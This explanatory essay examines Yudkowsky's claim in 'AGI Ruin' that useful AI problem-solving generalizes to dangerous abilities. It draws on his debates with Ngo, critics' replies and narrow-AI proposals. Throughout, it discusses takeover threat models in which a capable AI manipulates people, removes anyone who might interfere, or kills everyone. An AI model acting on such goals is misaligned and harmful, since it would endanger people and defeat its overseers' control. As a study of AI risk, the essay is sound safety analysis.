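# Yudkowsky's claim that useful problem-solving generalizes to dangerous problem-solving (point 8 of "AGI Ruin")

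## What point 8 says

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has argued for about two decades that an artificial intelligence much smarter than people would, by default, kill everyone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that for most of its history worked on the theory of making such systems safe. MIRI says it has shifted much of its effort since 2023 to warning the public and to AI governance. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made this argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare judged the book's central thesis unproven.

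*AGI Ruin* is a list of 43 points that Yudkowsky posted on the forum LessWrong on June 5, 2022. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever human minds can do. Yudkowsky describes the list as a poorly organized set of rants. Many of the points run to a long paragraph, but point 8 is one sentence.

In the first half of point 8, Yudkowsky claims that the best methods for solving the problems we want solved, which are also the ones optimization finds most easily, "readily generalize to problems we'd rather the AI not solve". Optimization here means the training procedure that produces a modern AI, which adjusts an enormous set of numbers a little at a time until the outputs score well on some task. The developers get whatever method happened to score well, rather than a program someone wrote by hand. Yudkowsky's example, in the second half, is that you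 can't build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

That "can't" is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky says in the preamble to *AGI Ruin* that nothing on the list is impossible in principle. He writes that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. His complaint is that we don't have that textbook and are not on course to write it in time. So point 8 is about what present methods, or anything much like them, will tend to produce, and it leaves open what an ideal engineer could build.

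### The red car and the blue car

To drive a red car, a system has to keep its lane, judge distances and brake in time, and none of these skills depends on the car's color. A developer who trains the system only on red cars will therefore get one that can also drive blue cars, even if they didn't intend to. The developer could add a check that cuts the engine whenever the car is blue, but the system would still have the ability to drive it.

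Yudkowsky had used the car example nine months earlier, in a long written discussion with Richard Ngo in September 2021. Ngo, a safety researcher, was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. He had suggested that people might build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to act on it. Yudkowsky answered that people ask for an AI that does X but not Y because they don't see what X and Y have in common. Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, interviewed Ngo about his analysis of the risks and his conversations with Yudkowsky.

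He then distinguished between being unable to do something and refusing to do it, which the one-sentence version does not. He allowed that someone could perhaps build a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to. But he said nobody could get a system that drives red cars very well and lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones merely because blue cars never came up in training. Later in the discussion he softened this claim, saying that a red-only driver could exist in principle, but that the first good driver found by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is likely to handle both colors.

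Such a system might never drive a blue car or need to. Yudkowsky's point was that it could readily do so if anything ever directed its thinking toward a blue car. From here on, "capability" means what a system could do if its thinking were directed at a task, whether or not it ever does that task.

The example of red and blue cars makes the claim easy to grasp but does almost nothing to prove it. Paint is irrelevant to driving, so skill with red cars obviously carries over to blue ones. The abilities that worry Yudkowsky, such as designing molecular machines and manipulating people, are much less alike, and the example doesn't show that skill at one would carry over to the other. He thinks they share far more than outsiders suppose because both draw on deep patterns of problem-solving, but he told Ngo that he had never had much luck explaining what they share.

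### Being able, refusing and wanting

To keep a patient unconscious for hours and then wake them up, an anesthesiologist must know how much of each drug the patient's body can tolerate. Anyone who knows that also knows roughly how much would be fatal, and no medical school could teach one without the other. If an heir asks for an overdose, the anesthesiologist will refuse. An anesthesiologist who was being blackmailed might agree, and would be just as skilled as before. Whether an anesthesiologist privately wants a patient dead is a separate question, and we couldn't be certain of the answer from exam results or years of good conduct.

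In point 8, Yudkowsky claims that an AI with certain useful abilities will also have dangerous ones. He does not predict there that the AI will use them, and he attributes no goals to it. Point 8 could be true of an AI that never hurt anyone, provided that it wanted nothing harmful or that its refusals always held.

Yudkowsky makes separate arguments for why a system with this ability would cause a catastrophe. Two of them appear at the start of the version on MIRI's website. Orthogonality is the thesis that intelligence can in principle serve almost any goal, so an intelligent system isn't automatically kind. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different goals all give a system reason to gather resources and get rid of anyone who might interfere. Much of the rest of the list concerns why training would fail to give a system the intended goals.

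Point 8 is easy to confuse with point 21, where Yudkowsky argues that once abilities start to carry over to new situations, they carry over further than good goals do. Point 21 compares abilities with goals, whereas point 8 compares abilities with other abilities. If somebody found a way to make good goals carry over perfectly, point 21 would be false but point 8 would be unaffected.

Because point 8 is about what a system can do rather than what it will do, good behavior is not evidence against it. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may or may not know how. A long record of good behavior is still encouraging evidence about whether a system will refuse harmful requests, and perhaps about its goals.

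### What the point does in the list

Yudkowsky expects that once one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five more will be able to within two years. He therefore concludes, in point 5, that a developer gains nothing by building a weak system and declaring victory. Such a system can be passively safe, meaning that it is too weak to do great harm even if every precaution fails. He compares it to a sponge, which is also passively safe but would not prevent Facebook AI Research, his stock example of a careless lab, from destroying the world six months later.

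Somebody must therefore use a powerful AI to stop the others. Point 6 calls this a "pivotal act", an act large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. (The edition on MIRI's site has "pivotal use" instead, but the wording of point 8 is the same.) Yudkowsky's usual example is using nanomachines to find and burn all GPUs, the chips that AI systems train and run on. He says he doesn't advocate this, but offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take.

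In point 7 he argues that no weak system could perform such an act. He reasons that people can't do it unaided now, so they would need a machine that can solve problems they were nowhere near solving themselves, and they couldn't rely on weakness to keep such a machine safe. He grants that setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments would be cool, but says it wouldn't stop anyone.

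This still leaves open the possibility of a narrow system, one that is good at one kind of task and of little use outside it. An AI might be superhuman at molecular engineering, for example, but know nothing about people, computer networks or its own existence. It would have the skill its makers need without the abilities that could hurt them. Point 8 is meant to rule this out. If the engineering skill comes from methods that work across many kinds of task, including tasks the system never trained on, then the makers have a general system whether they wanted one or not. The leading companies want one anyway. MIRI's *The Problem* observes that their stated aim is AI that is general enough to do anything a human can.

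Point 9 concludes that the builders of a safe and useful AI would have to run a system that is able to kill everyone but that they have successfully designed not to. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless certain design features keep working. Because the system is able to kill everyone, all the safety has to come from what it wants and what it refuses to do.

Lawsen (2022) wrote in *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'* that point 9 just restates point 7. That is true if "weak" in point 7 already covers the lopsided system. If "weak" means weak at everything, as Yudkowsky's examples suggest, then point 9 doesn't follow from point 7 without point 8.

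Readers at the time found point 8 the easiest of the five to accept. Lawsen's whole comment was "Yep". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered the list point by point in *On AGI Ruin* (2022), wrote "Yes, obviously". Point 8 was also among the points with the most agreement in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022), which gave the verdicts of eight team members. Some of the eight worked from a short summary that contained only the first half of the sentence, leaving out the part about cars. The team also warned that people often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk.

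The disagreement was over the neighboring points. The DeepMind group had some of its strongest disagreements with point 6. They thought that the period of acute danger has to end somehow, but rejected the idea of a few people ending it with a single dramatic act. They were divided on points 5, 7 and 9, and one member suggested that narrow AI could help people cooperate. Mowshowitz had different doubts about point 7. He noted that humans are capable of dangerous thinking too and might carry out a pivotal act by themselves. He added that anyone who had a workable idea for one would keep quiet about it, so the lack of public proposals proves little.

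A person can therefore readily agree with point 8 and still reject point 9. Agreeing with point 8 settles less than it seems to, because so much depends on how useful an AI needs to be.

### Two ways to read it

Yudkowsky doesn't say in point 8 how far problem-solving skill generalizes. On a broad reading, an AI that becomes very good at anything becomes good at everything. On a conditional reading, any skill strong enough to end the danger comes with dangerous skills, but weaker skills may not.

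Taken alone, the sentence leans toward the broad reading. Nothing in it limits the claim to hard problems, and the phrase about "all" red-car-driving algorithms seems to allow no exceptions. But point 8 follows three points about what it would take to stop every other developer, so the problems "we want an AI to solve" are most naturally read as the ones whose solution would do that. At least one of the DeepMind researchers read it this way and agreed with point 8 "conditional on #5".

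The discussion with Ngo is better evidence, and it clearly favors the conditional reading. Ngo remarked that machines already outperform people at quite a few tasks without being general enough even to try to take over the world. Yudkowsky fully agreed. He said that how soon an AI's skill spreads to dangerous domains depends on the skill. He expected this to happen more slowly with theorem-proving, and was much more worried about the profitable uses of AI and every use he could think of that would save the world. He also raised the question of whether an AI could be good only at designing nanosystems, without being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. He answered, "Perhaps, but not by default", and added that he didn't know how to build one. Allowing that such an AI might be possible is inconsistent with the broad reading.

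The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but can do nothing else, which is enough to refute the broad reading of point 8. It doesn't refute the conditional reading, because no level of skill at chess will stop a rival laboratory from training a dangerous AI.

The conditional reading is more plausible but harder to test. No existing system could perform a pivotal act, so nobody can observe which other abilities such a system would have. The evidence has to come from weaker systems and from arguments about what training tends to produce. A critic can challenge this reading by showing that some narrow system would be useful enough, or that developers can leave the dangerous abilities out of a powerful system, or remove them later, without losing the abilities they need.

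## Why optimization might find general methods

Point 8 comes with no argument attached. Yudkowsky had given most of one the year before, in the first two written conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and he added a little more in point 22 of *AGI Ruin*. He never set it out as a list of premises, but his remarks fit together roughly like this:

1. Hard tasks in very different domains share a structure. Each is a search for actions whose results score well against a goal.
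2. Training finds a method that exploits this structure more easily than it finds many separate tricks.
3. Such a method works wherever the structure recurs, including in domains that training never covered.
4. Dangerous tasks have the same structure.

Yudkowsky states the first two outright. His only claim about how widely such a method applies is that a simple pattern can generalize very widely, so the word "wherever" is a reconstruction. He mostly assumes that dangerous tasks have the same structure. He comes closest to saying so when he tells Ngo that chipping flint handaxes and taking over the world are deeply connected by default, if the chipper learned to make handaxes "in a very general way". Much of the dispute is about when a system would learn anything that way. Yudkowsky's answer was that it depends on how hard you optimize.

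### A lookup table for driving

Suppose that a driver can meet 1,000 different road situations, in a car of any of ten colors. A table of the right action for each situation has 1,000 entries if it ignores color and 10,000 if it treats each color separately. If training covers all ten colors, the shorter table is much easier to learn, because each lesson from a red car also improves driving in cars of the other nine colors.

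Training on red cars alone removes that saving, since a red-only table also has just 1,000 entries. But a red-only table needs a color check, which never improves the score during training. A training procedure that favors simple solutions will leave the check out, and the resulting system can drive cars of all ten colors. If the developer added the check afterward, the system would refuse to drive cars of other colors but would keep the ability, since all 1,000 entries would still be there.

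This works only because the right action is the same for every color. Chess and driving share almost no entries, so a perfect table of chess moves doesn't help a system decide when to brake. For skill to carry over between them, the system has to have learned a procedure that can fill in tables by predicting what each action would lead to, scoring the results and picking the best action.

A general method has to work out how an unfamiliar domain behaves as well as search it for good actions. A chess program searches very well, but its programmers supplied the rules of chess, and it has no way to find out how cars behave. When Ngo asked Yudkowsky what separates a human-level chess player from a system that could colonize galaxies, part of Yudkowsky's answer was the ability to learn new domains. The argument doesn't apply to a system that can only search.

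### What hard tasks have in common

Yudkowsky calls this kind of search "consequentialism", by analogy with the moral theory that judges actions by their consequences. "Means-end search" is a clearer name. It can be recognized when the same result follows from different starting points. A person who starts in two different places will find food from both, using quite different movements, so something in them must in effect be selecting movements that end in food.

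A general method doesn't have to involve conscious planning. Yudkowsky suggested that when a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain. The adjusted parts later work together to catch mice, even if none of them is visibly running a search.

Ngo doubted that every impressive ability works like this. The visual cortex recognizes objects without searching for high-scoring results, and he thought mathematics was closer to that than to running a company, which takes long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods. Yudkowsky replied that no animal consists only of a visual cortex, and that human mathematicians pursue goals too, since they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He allowed that machine theorem-proving might be an exception.

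Yudkowsky distinguishes deep patterns, which are problem-solving methods that carry over to new domains, from shallow ones, which are memorized regularities that don't. He and Ngo roughly agreed that one could test for the difference by giving a system a problem slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. Yudkowsky began to give the example of a model that can multiply 27 by 18 but can't find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 by 18 meters. He withdrew it because Codex, OpenAI's programming model at the time, had shown that the two problems were more closely related than the example implied.

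Yudkowsky described GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as an enormous number of interacting shallow patterns. Ngo disagreed in a statement of his views, which the two published with comments. He thought memorization and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum, because a system that memorizes more and more patterns eventually has to represent them more abstractly. He admitted that he came to this view only after seeing the GPT models.

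The question came up again in November 2021, in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, expected AI's rules of thumb to become less shallow gradually, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. The most capable systems could end up general either way, but a gradual change would leave a longer period in which systems are useful and not yet very dangerous.

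If people can't see what proving theorems has in common with making handaxes and manipulating humans, Yudkowsky expected them to overestimate how easily one ability can exist without the others. He thought Ngo would find it more plausible that skill at proving theorems could carry over to the other two tasks if Ngo knew how people reuse their reasoning about handaxes and other humans to prove theorems.

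Ngo answered that we also have the opposite bias, lumping human abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who had never heard of eyes and ears and would be too quick to assume that any being that can see can also hear. So ignorance by itself is no reason to expect abilities to occur together, because whether they do depends on what they share.

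### What training finds first

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, because tasks could share a structure that training never exploits. Yudkowsky reasons that a difficult problem contains many subproblems. Solving each with its own trick would require finding many tricks, so he expects most search methods to first find a set of overlapping patterns that solves them all. In point 22, he adds that a relatively simple core explains why complicated minds work, and that this is why general intelligence exists instead of many unrelated special-purpose solutions.

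Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly human history. Our ancestors who were better at chipping handaxes and scheming against one another had more children. The genes favored by this selection also produce people who can build nuclear power plants, although that ability never helped our ancestors have more children.

He also pointed out that iron claws would be useful to plenty of animals, but no species evolved the separate tricks of finding ore, making charcoal and firing a furnace. He conceded that animals are an unreliable guide to AI, since computers play chess and no animal does. Ngo added that some things, such as a spinning wheel, are trivial for engineers but very hard for evolution.

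His other evidence comes from an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson. As Yudkowsky tells it, Hanson thought in 2008 that an AI would need training in many specific domains and wouldn't generalize between them. Yudkowsky argued that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they can still design cars. GPT-3 later turned out to have a simpler design than the systems Yudkowsky had been defending, and it generalized more than he had said those systems would.

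That is a fair point against Hanson, but it fits badly with the rest of the argument. If GPT-3 is a mass of shallow patterns, as Yudkowsky believes, then its breadth didn't come from a deep method. Ngo noticed this, and said that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Hanson's, but also some evidence against tying reasoning closely to pursuing goals, since the model could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent.

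Ngo's main objection to the human evidence was that our species has an unusual history. Humans evolved while trying to survive in tribes where gaining power was an advantage, and natural selection did very little to make us good at science. An AI trained on scientific questions would have a different history, and it might become superb at science while still lacking human abilities such as understanding its own situation or keeping a project going for months.

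Some of this is about what the AI would want, which point 8 doesn't address. The rest is about ability, which matters here because an AI that can't keep track of a plan for a month can't carry out a month-long plan, no matter who asks it to.

Ngo then proposed estimating the danger of an AI that designs nanomachines by asking how much extra reward it would get in training from modeling people, compared with getting better at its job. Yudkowsky replied that humans didn't get nuclear power by being rewarded for it, so a small reward for an ability doesn't show that an AI will lack it. Ngo said this holds only under a further condition, which he called the genomic bottleneck.

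The idea is that selection favored brains that are good at learning unfamiliar things, because children don't inherit what their parents know and have to learn it again. A neural network is under much less pressure of that kind, because training stores what the network learns in its weights and keeps building on it.

Yudkowsky accepted that the bottleneck helps explain why humans generalize, and he thought that an AI trained without anything like it might become dangerous more slowly. He is more dismissive of the difference in point 15 of *AGI Ruin*, which discusses whether good goals would survive a sudden growth in ability. He argues there that human evolution is the only case we have of an optimization process producing general intelligence, and that people who discount it have no equally relevant case to offer instead. That is a reason to take the human case seriously, but we can't tell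 from a single case which of its features produced the generality, and Ngo had named a plausible one that AI training lacks.

Ngo also explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. Their brains are very similar and the two lineages separated fairly recently, so he doubted that humans had acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking. He proposed that chimpanzees have a good deal of general intelligence but lack small adaptations that would direct it toward skills like toolmaking. Those adaptations would have been of little use before there was a culture to learn from, and culture accumulates only when individuals copy one another accurately. Once humans could do that, their abilities grew quickly. AIs train on human culture from the start, so Ngo didn't expect them to get the same sudden boost.

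If this is right, the rise of humans is only weak evidence for a core of general intelligence that makes every domain accessible at once. Yudkowsky had claimed that learning more specifics would predictably move people toward his view. But in a later discussion between the two, Ngo reported that studying the chimpanzee case had moved him away from it, at least on whether AI would advance as suddenly as humans did. Yudkowsky replied that the history of AI will probably have odd thresholds too, and that it looks smooth in advance only because nobody knows yet what will happen.

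Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, made a better reply in the comments on Ngo's statement. She thought it plausible that predicting the world is much more similar to influencing it than surviving among chimpanzees is to doing science. That similarity would support Yudkowsky's conclusion whatever happened in human evolution.

### How far the method carries

In another of their conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about why human problem-solving works in the modern world, even though evolution shaped it for a different environment. Ngo thought it works because people can reflect on their own reasoning, or because the two environments are very similar. Yudkowsky said that reflection isn't needed. In his view, the brain is large but the coherence that makes it effective is simple, and a very simple pattern can carry over even when the similarities between environments are weak.

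Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who thinks the danger is much lower, objects to this use of evolution. Most of Pope (2023), *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, is about whether an AI would acquire good values, but part of it concerns generality. Pope argues that evolution gave humans a learning process rather than particular skills, and that each person then learns from their own surroundings. On this view, modern and ancestral humans each start learning from scratch, with different training data.

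On this view, the handaxe maker and the reactor engineer are like two separately trained AI systems. The handaxe argument compares the two, but Yudkowsky needs a case in which one trained system goes beyond its training. What the two humans share corresponds to an AI's architecture and training code. Pope notes that engineers developed the transformer, the design behind current language models, for language, and that with almost no changes it can also learn to recognize images, navigate games and process audio. But it has to train on each of these first, so a transformer trained only on audio can't navigate a game.

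The handaxe argument is considerably weaker once we separate the learning process from what it has learned, as Pope does. Builders can use I-beams and rivets for both bridges and towers, but that doesn't mean a bridge can serve as a tower. Pope still thinks that the most powerful learning processes are simple and general, and that gradient descent already has a strong bias toward simple solutions. That bias is what makes the color check disappear in the driving example. A trained system can also learn, as language models do when they pick up some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, with no further training. The better they get at this, the less reassuring Pope's distinction is.

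Ngo thought a system could have a little means-end reasoning without having a lot. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It becomes very good at understanding the data, but if it runs for a month it forgets what it is doing, because its training never required a longer memory.

Yudkowsky answered with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, was trained with an attention window of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then worked with about 4,000. This tenfold increase didn't surprise him or Ngo. Yudkowsky said a hundredfold increase wouldn't surprise him either, while Ngo would have been a little surprised. Yudkowsky also thought that the amount of such reasoning matters less than the machinery behind it, just as making one mRNA vaccine would be almost as hard for someone in the sixteenth century as making millions.

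Carl Shulman, a researcher who also commented on Ngo's statement, suggested that a small drop in the error rate per step can greatly improve a long chain of reasoning. If a plan has 100 steps and each works 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan works about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it works about 90 percent of the time. Shulman's list of fields that might benefit includes strategy and persuasion as well as programming and engineering.

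The premise about dangerous tasks drew less resistance. Ngo described a planner that only solves hypothetical problems, and Yudkowsky agreed that it might be somewhat safer than a system that acts. But anyone could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical, and it would then produce plans for the real world without being changed. The two systems do different things but have the same capability. A planner needs knowledge as well as method, though, so one that knew no virology and had no way to learn it couldn't design a virus, however well it searched.

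### Loose steps and a missing explanation

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries, grants in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that many of Yudkowsky's points about generalization are roughly right, but calls them too sloppy to support conclusions "after several steps of inference". He makes the same criticism of Yudkowsky's reasoning about the deep nature of consequentialism. He thinks that how machine learning generalizes is a subtle question, and that researchers can learn a lot about it in advance but mostly haven't yet.

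Christiano gives these criticisms with little argument, but the four premises show what he could have in mind. The first premise treats "structure" as a feature of tasks, in that chess and driving are both searches for good actions, while the third requires a structure that the same machinery can exploit in both tasks. Two tasks can fit the same abstract description even when the systems that solve them have nothing in common, as with a chess program and a self-driving car. The second premise therefore has to connect shared task structure to shared machinery, and the evidence for it is mostly an analogy with evolution. Christiano also finds that analogy relatively weak, since people can shape an AI's training deliberately. He prefers a comparison with animal breeding, although his example, breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction, is about goals and not abilities.

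The gap is hard to fill because Yudkowsky has struggled to explain what these tasks share. He told Ngo that he understood the general idea of optimization only after working through three examples: human intelligence, evolution and a time-travel story he was writing. Other people would need their own exercises, and he doesn't know which ones to set. He also withholds some specifics because he thinks that publishing his ideas about how to build a general intelligence would do harm if they are correct and prove nothing if they are wrong.

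Yudkowsky could still be right, since people often know things they can't explain, but we can't simply adopt his confidence. Ngo couldn't tell whether "consequentialism" was a precise concept or an evocative metaphor, so he asked for predictions made in advance as another way to check. Yudkowsky replied that consequentialism is more like probability theory or calculus than a theory of gravity, and that the proper question is how we know real systems end up close to the abstraction. His reply is reasonable, but settling that question requires evidence about real systems.

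A sound abstraction has also misled Yudkowsky before. In his debate with Hanson, he concentrated on AIs that improve themselves and overlooked the more mundane possibility that developers would first get powerful systems by adding computing power. He maintains that he was right about self-improvement and that other things happened sooner, but he concedes that he could be making a similar mistake elsewhere. If he is, deep methods could be as dangerous as he believes but arrive only after shallower systems have done much of the work he thinks requires deep methods.

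## Whether a narrow system can be useful enough

Yudkowsky's objection to narrow AI is that he can't think of a job for it, not that it is impossible. When Ngo kept describing AIs with some faculty weakened, Yudkowsky replied that he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock could save the world.

The most promising case Yudkowsky could think of was theorem-proving. He said that if aliens would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory, there would be a plausible way to save the world. People could build a system that memorized a vast number of shallow patterns from practice proofs and then searched very deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as humans do. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out. If someone found a real pivotal act that consisted only of proving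 theorems, he would consider this the obvious research to pursue.

Ngo had in mind a stronger system that understands mathematics better than people do and perhaps understands nothing else. Yudkowsky thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were about as smart as a village idiot, but he was more concerned about one at Einstein's level.

### From proofs to nanomachines

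Yudkowsky's worry about a task depends on what the AI has to think about to do it. He puts proofs that a computer can check at the safe end, because they don't have to describe anything on Earth and the AI doesn't have to explain them to anyone.

Analyzing data is riskier than proving theorems because it requires forming hypotheses about the real world. But an AI that studied the results of a particle collider wouldn't have to choose any actions if it had neither built nor run the collider. Yudkowsky agreed that this makes the task safer than ordinary science, but he warned that training might still produce an AI that can plan experiments, if that were a simple way to solve the problem.

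Active science requires means-end search, which is choosing actions by their consequences. To find out which of two hypotheses is right, for example, a scientist looks for an experiment that will turn out differently depending on the answer.

Designing nanomachines is more dangerous still, because they would have to work in the open world, with all its complicated details. Yudkowsky considers even this less dangerous than having an AI solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. He thinks an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail to do that.

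These are good reasons to think the later tasks are more dangerous. Yudkowsky also thinks the safe tasks are too weak to help, and he said it was no coincidence that nanomachines offer a path to a pivotal act while the Riemann hypothesis doesn't. His support for this is much weaker. It is only that he couldn't think of a safe task that would save the world, and other people might think of one.

Yudkowsky does see some value in keeping an AI narrow. He guessed that the first usable alignment method would be 98 percent stopping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need, and 2 percent getting it to think about one dangerous topic without coming up with a plan that kills everyone. One tactic he mentioned was to slowly raise some internal limit, such as how much text the AI can attend to at once, and to stop as soon as the AI could solve the problem.

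### The Riemann hypothesis

In September 2021 Ngo predicted that AIs would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while still far from general. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world ends.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's language model, Claude. He released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that the proof was about 17 million lines long and reported the next day that four separate checks had found no errors. Mathematicians could therefore trust the proof before anybody understood it, which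 is why theorem-proving had looked relatively safe to Yudkowsky.

But Claude is a general system that people also use for conversation and programming, unlike the shallow prover Yudkowsky imagined. Even if Anthropic gave it extra training in mathematics, it first learned from text on many subjects. It also had expert help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a Quanta Magazine report that the proof took months of repeated work guided by Alpöge. By Alpöge's account, he steered the project to the right setting by analogy with a simpler case, and Claude then got far ahead of him.

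So the proof doesn't show whether a narrow system could have done the job. Anthropic had commercial reasons to build a general model whether or not mathematics needed one, and Claude's breadth didn't come from learning to prove theorems. A fair test of point 8 would be to train a system on mathematics alone until it was superhuman, then see what else it could do.

Yudkowsky took the news badly. In a post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is below weapons grade, though the same process might reach it. This is consistent with what he told Ngo, since a warning sign is only useful if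 it comes before the disaster.

His reason was that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Like the handaxe argument, this seems to be about the learning process, not about what one trained system can do. If one training recipe works for every testable subject, a developer could use it to make an AI that knows only mathematics. Another developer could use it to make an AI that designs better AIs, even if the first chose not to.

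Williams (2026) suggests in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the ability to solve such a problem may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. If so, AI models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how much specialized training improves other abilities.

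### Narrow systems in biology

AlphaFold is a much clearer case of a useful narrow system. Google DeepMind developed it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, a job that used to take months or years of laboratory work. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or make a plan, and its ability to predict protein shapes doesn't carry over to anything outside molecular biology.

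AlphaFold is better evidence than chess against the broad reading of point 8, that great skill at one thing brings skill at everything, because predicting protein shapes is useful in the real world. It doesn't count against the conditional reading. AlphaFold does something close to analyzing data it didn't collect, while biologists decide which molecules are worth making and why. It has sped up their work, but it does nothing to stop a careless laboratory from training a dangerous AI.

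A narrow system can also be dangerous itself. Some drug-design models estimate how toxic a molecule would be so that chemists can avoid harmful compounds, and someone who wanted to cause harm could use the same estimates to find them.

In a 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He said that if he were free to write any law, he might exempt AIs trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Training would have to exclude internet text and stop before the AIs started talking or planning. He said he would drop the exemption immediately if it complicated the halt.

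The two conditions make sense given his theory. An AI that has never read the internet will know little about people, and one that can't plan presumably lacks the general method that worries him. He evidently thought AI could do some worthwhile biology within those limits. But under his proposal governments would already be stopping dangerous projects, so the biology AI wouldn't have to do that and would only need to be useful in the ordinary sense.

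### Proposals for staying narrow

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that we should picture advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent. Developers already build separate systems for separate tasks. As they automate more of this development, they could keep adding services, each with a bounded job and limited resources. One service might design a circuit and another might look for flaws in it. Building new services would itself be a service. In his view, the services together could do whatever a general agent can, without any of them needing to pursue long-term goals of its own.

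The collection as a whole, however, is general. If the services can together design nanomachines, whoever directs them can have nanomachines designed, so point 8 applies to the collection even if it doesn't apply to any single service. The service that builds new services is also hard to keep narrow, because it has to work out how to do unfamiliar tasks. Drexler's approach does give people more places to inspect and interrupt the work than a single large network would. But since 2019, the leading companies have mostly worked on single models that can do many things.

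Christiano expects early powerful systems to work a little like Drexler's services. He thinks they will learn skills on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large projects, with people doing much of the work at first. He thinks Yudkowsky overlooks this possibility when doubting that training on safe tasks can lead to nanotechnology.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He thinks developers could still build "tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. To prevent that combination, he would limit the computing power used to train and run AI, and impose strict legal liability on anyone who combines all three.

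This works best for systems like AlphaFold, which lack generality. But a system that is intelligent and general but not autonomous, like Ngo's planner for hypothetical problems, already has the dangerous capabilities. Autonomy is also fairly easy to add, since a programmer can write a loop that carries out the model's suggestions, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step.

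Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to leave out agency altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would quantify their uncertainty. The system could help with research, and it could also guard against a more dangerous AI by estimating how likely each action that AI proposes is to cause harm, and blocking the risky ones.

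But a Scientist AI wouldn't be narrow. It would know about many subjects, and someone could ask it which actions were most likely to bring about a given result. When Ngo raised the idea of AIs that only answer questions, Yudkowsky asked him what restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without requiring an engine that generalizes dangerously. There is no good answer to that in Bengio's proposal, though it may not need one. The system is supposed to be safe because it has no goals of its own, so the proposal could succeed even if point 8 is true. The system's operators would still have to control what people asked it.

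### How much power is enough

Mowshowitz accepted point 8 outright, but one of the DeepMind researchers accepted it only on the condition that a weak system isn't enough, which is point 5. That condition matters because the team members who commented on point 5 in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* disagreed about it. Two agreed with Yudkowsky, one of them assuming that the world can't cooperate to avoid building AGI. The member who hoped that narrow AI could help people cooperate disagreed, and two others disagreed on principle because they thought researchers should be trying to work out how fairly narrow systems could reduce the risk. These opinions date from before ChatGPT came out, so they don't show what the team thinks now. Point 8 leaves open how powerful a system or plan has to be to save the world, which was the first question on the team's list of unresolved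 disagreements.

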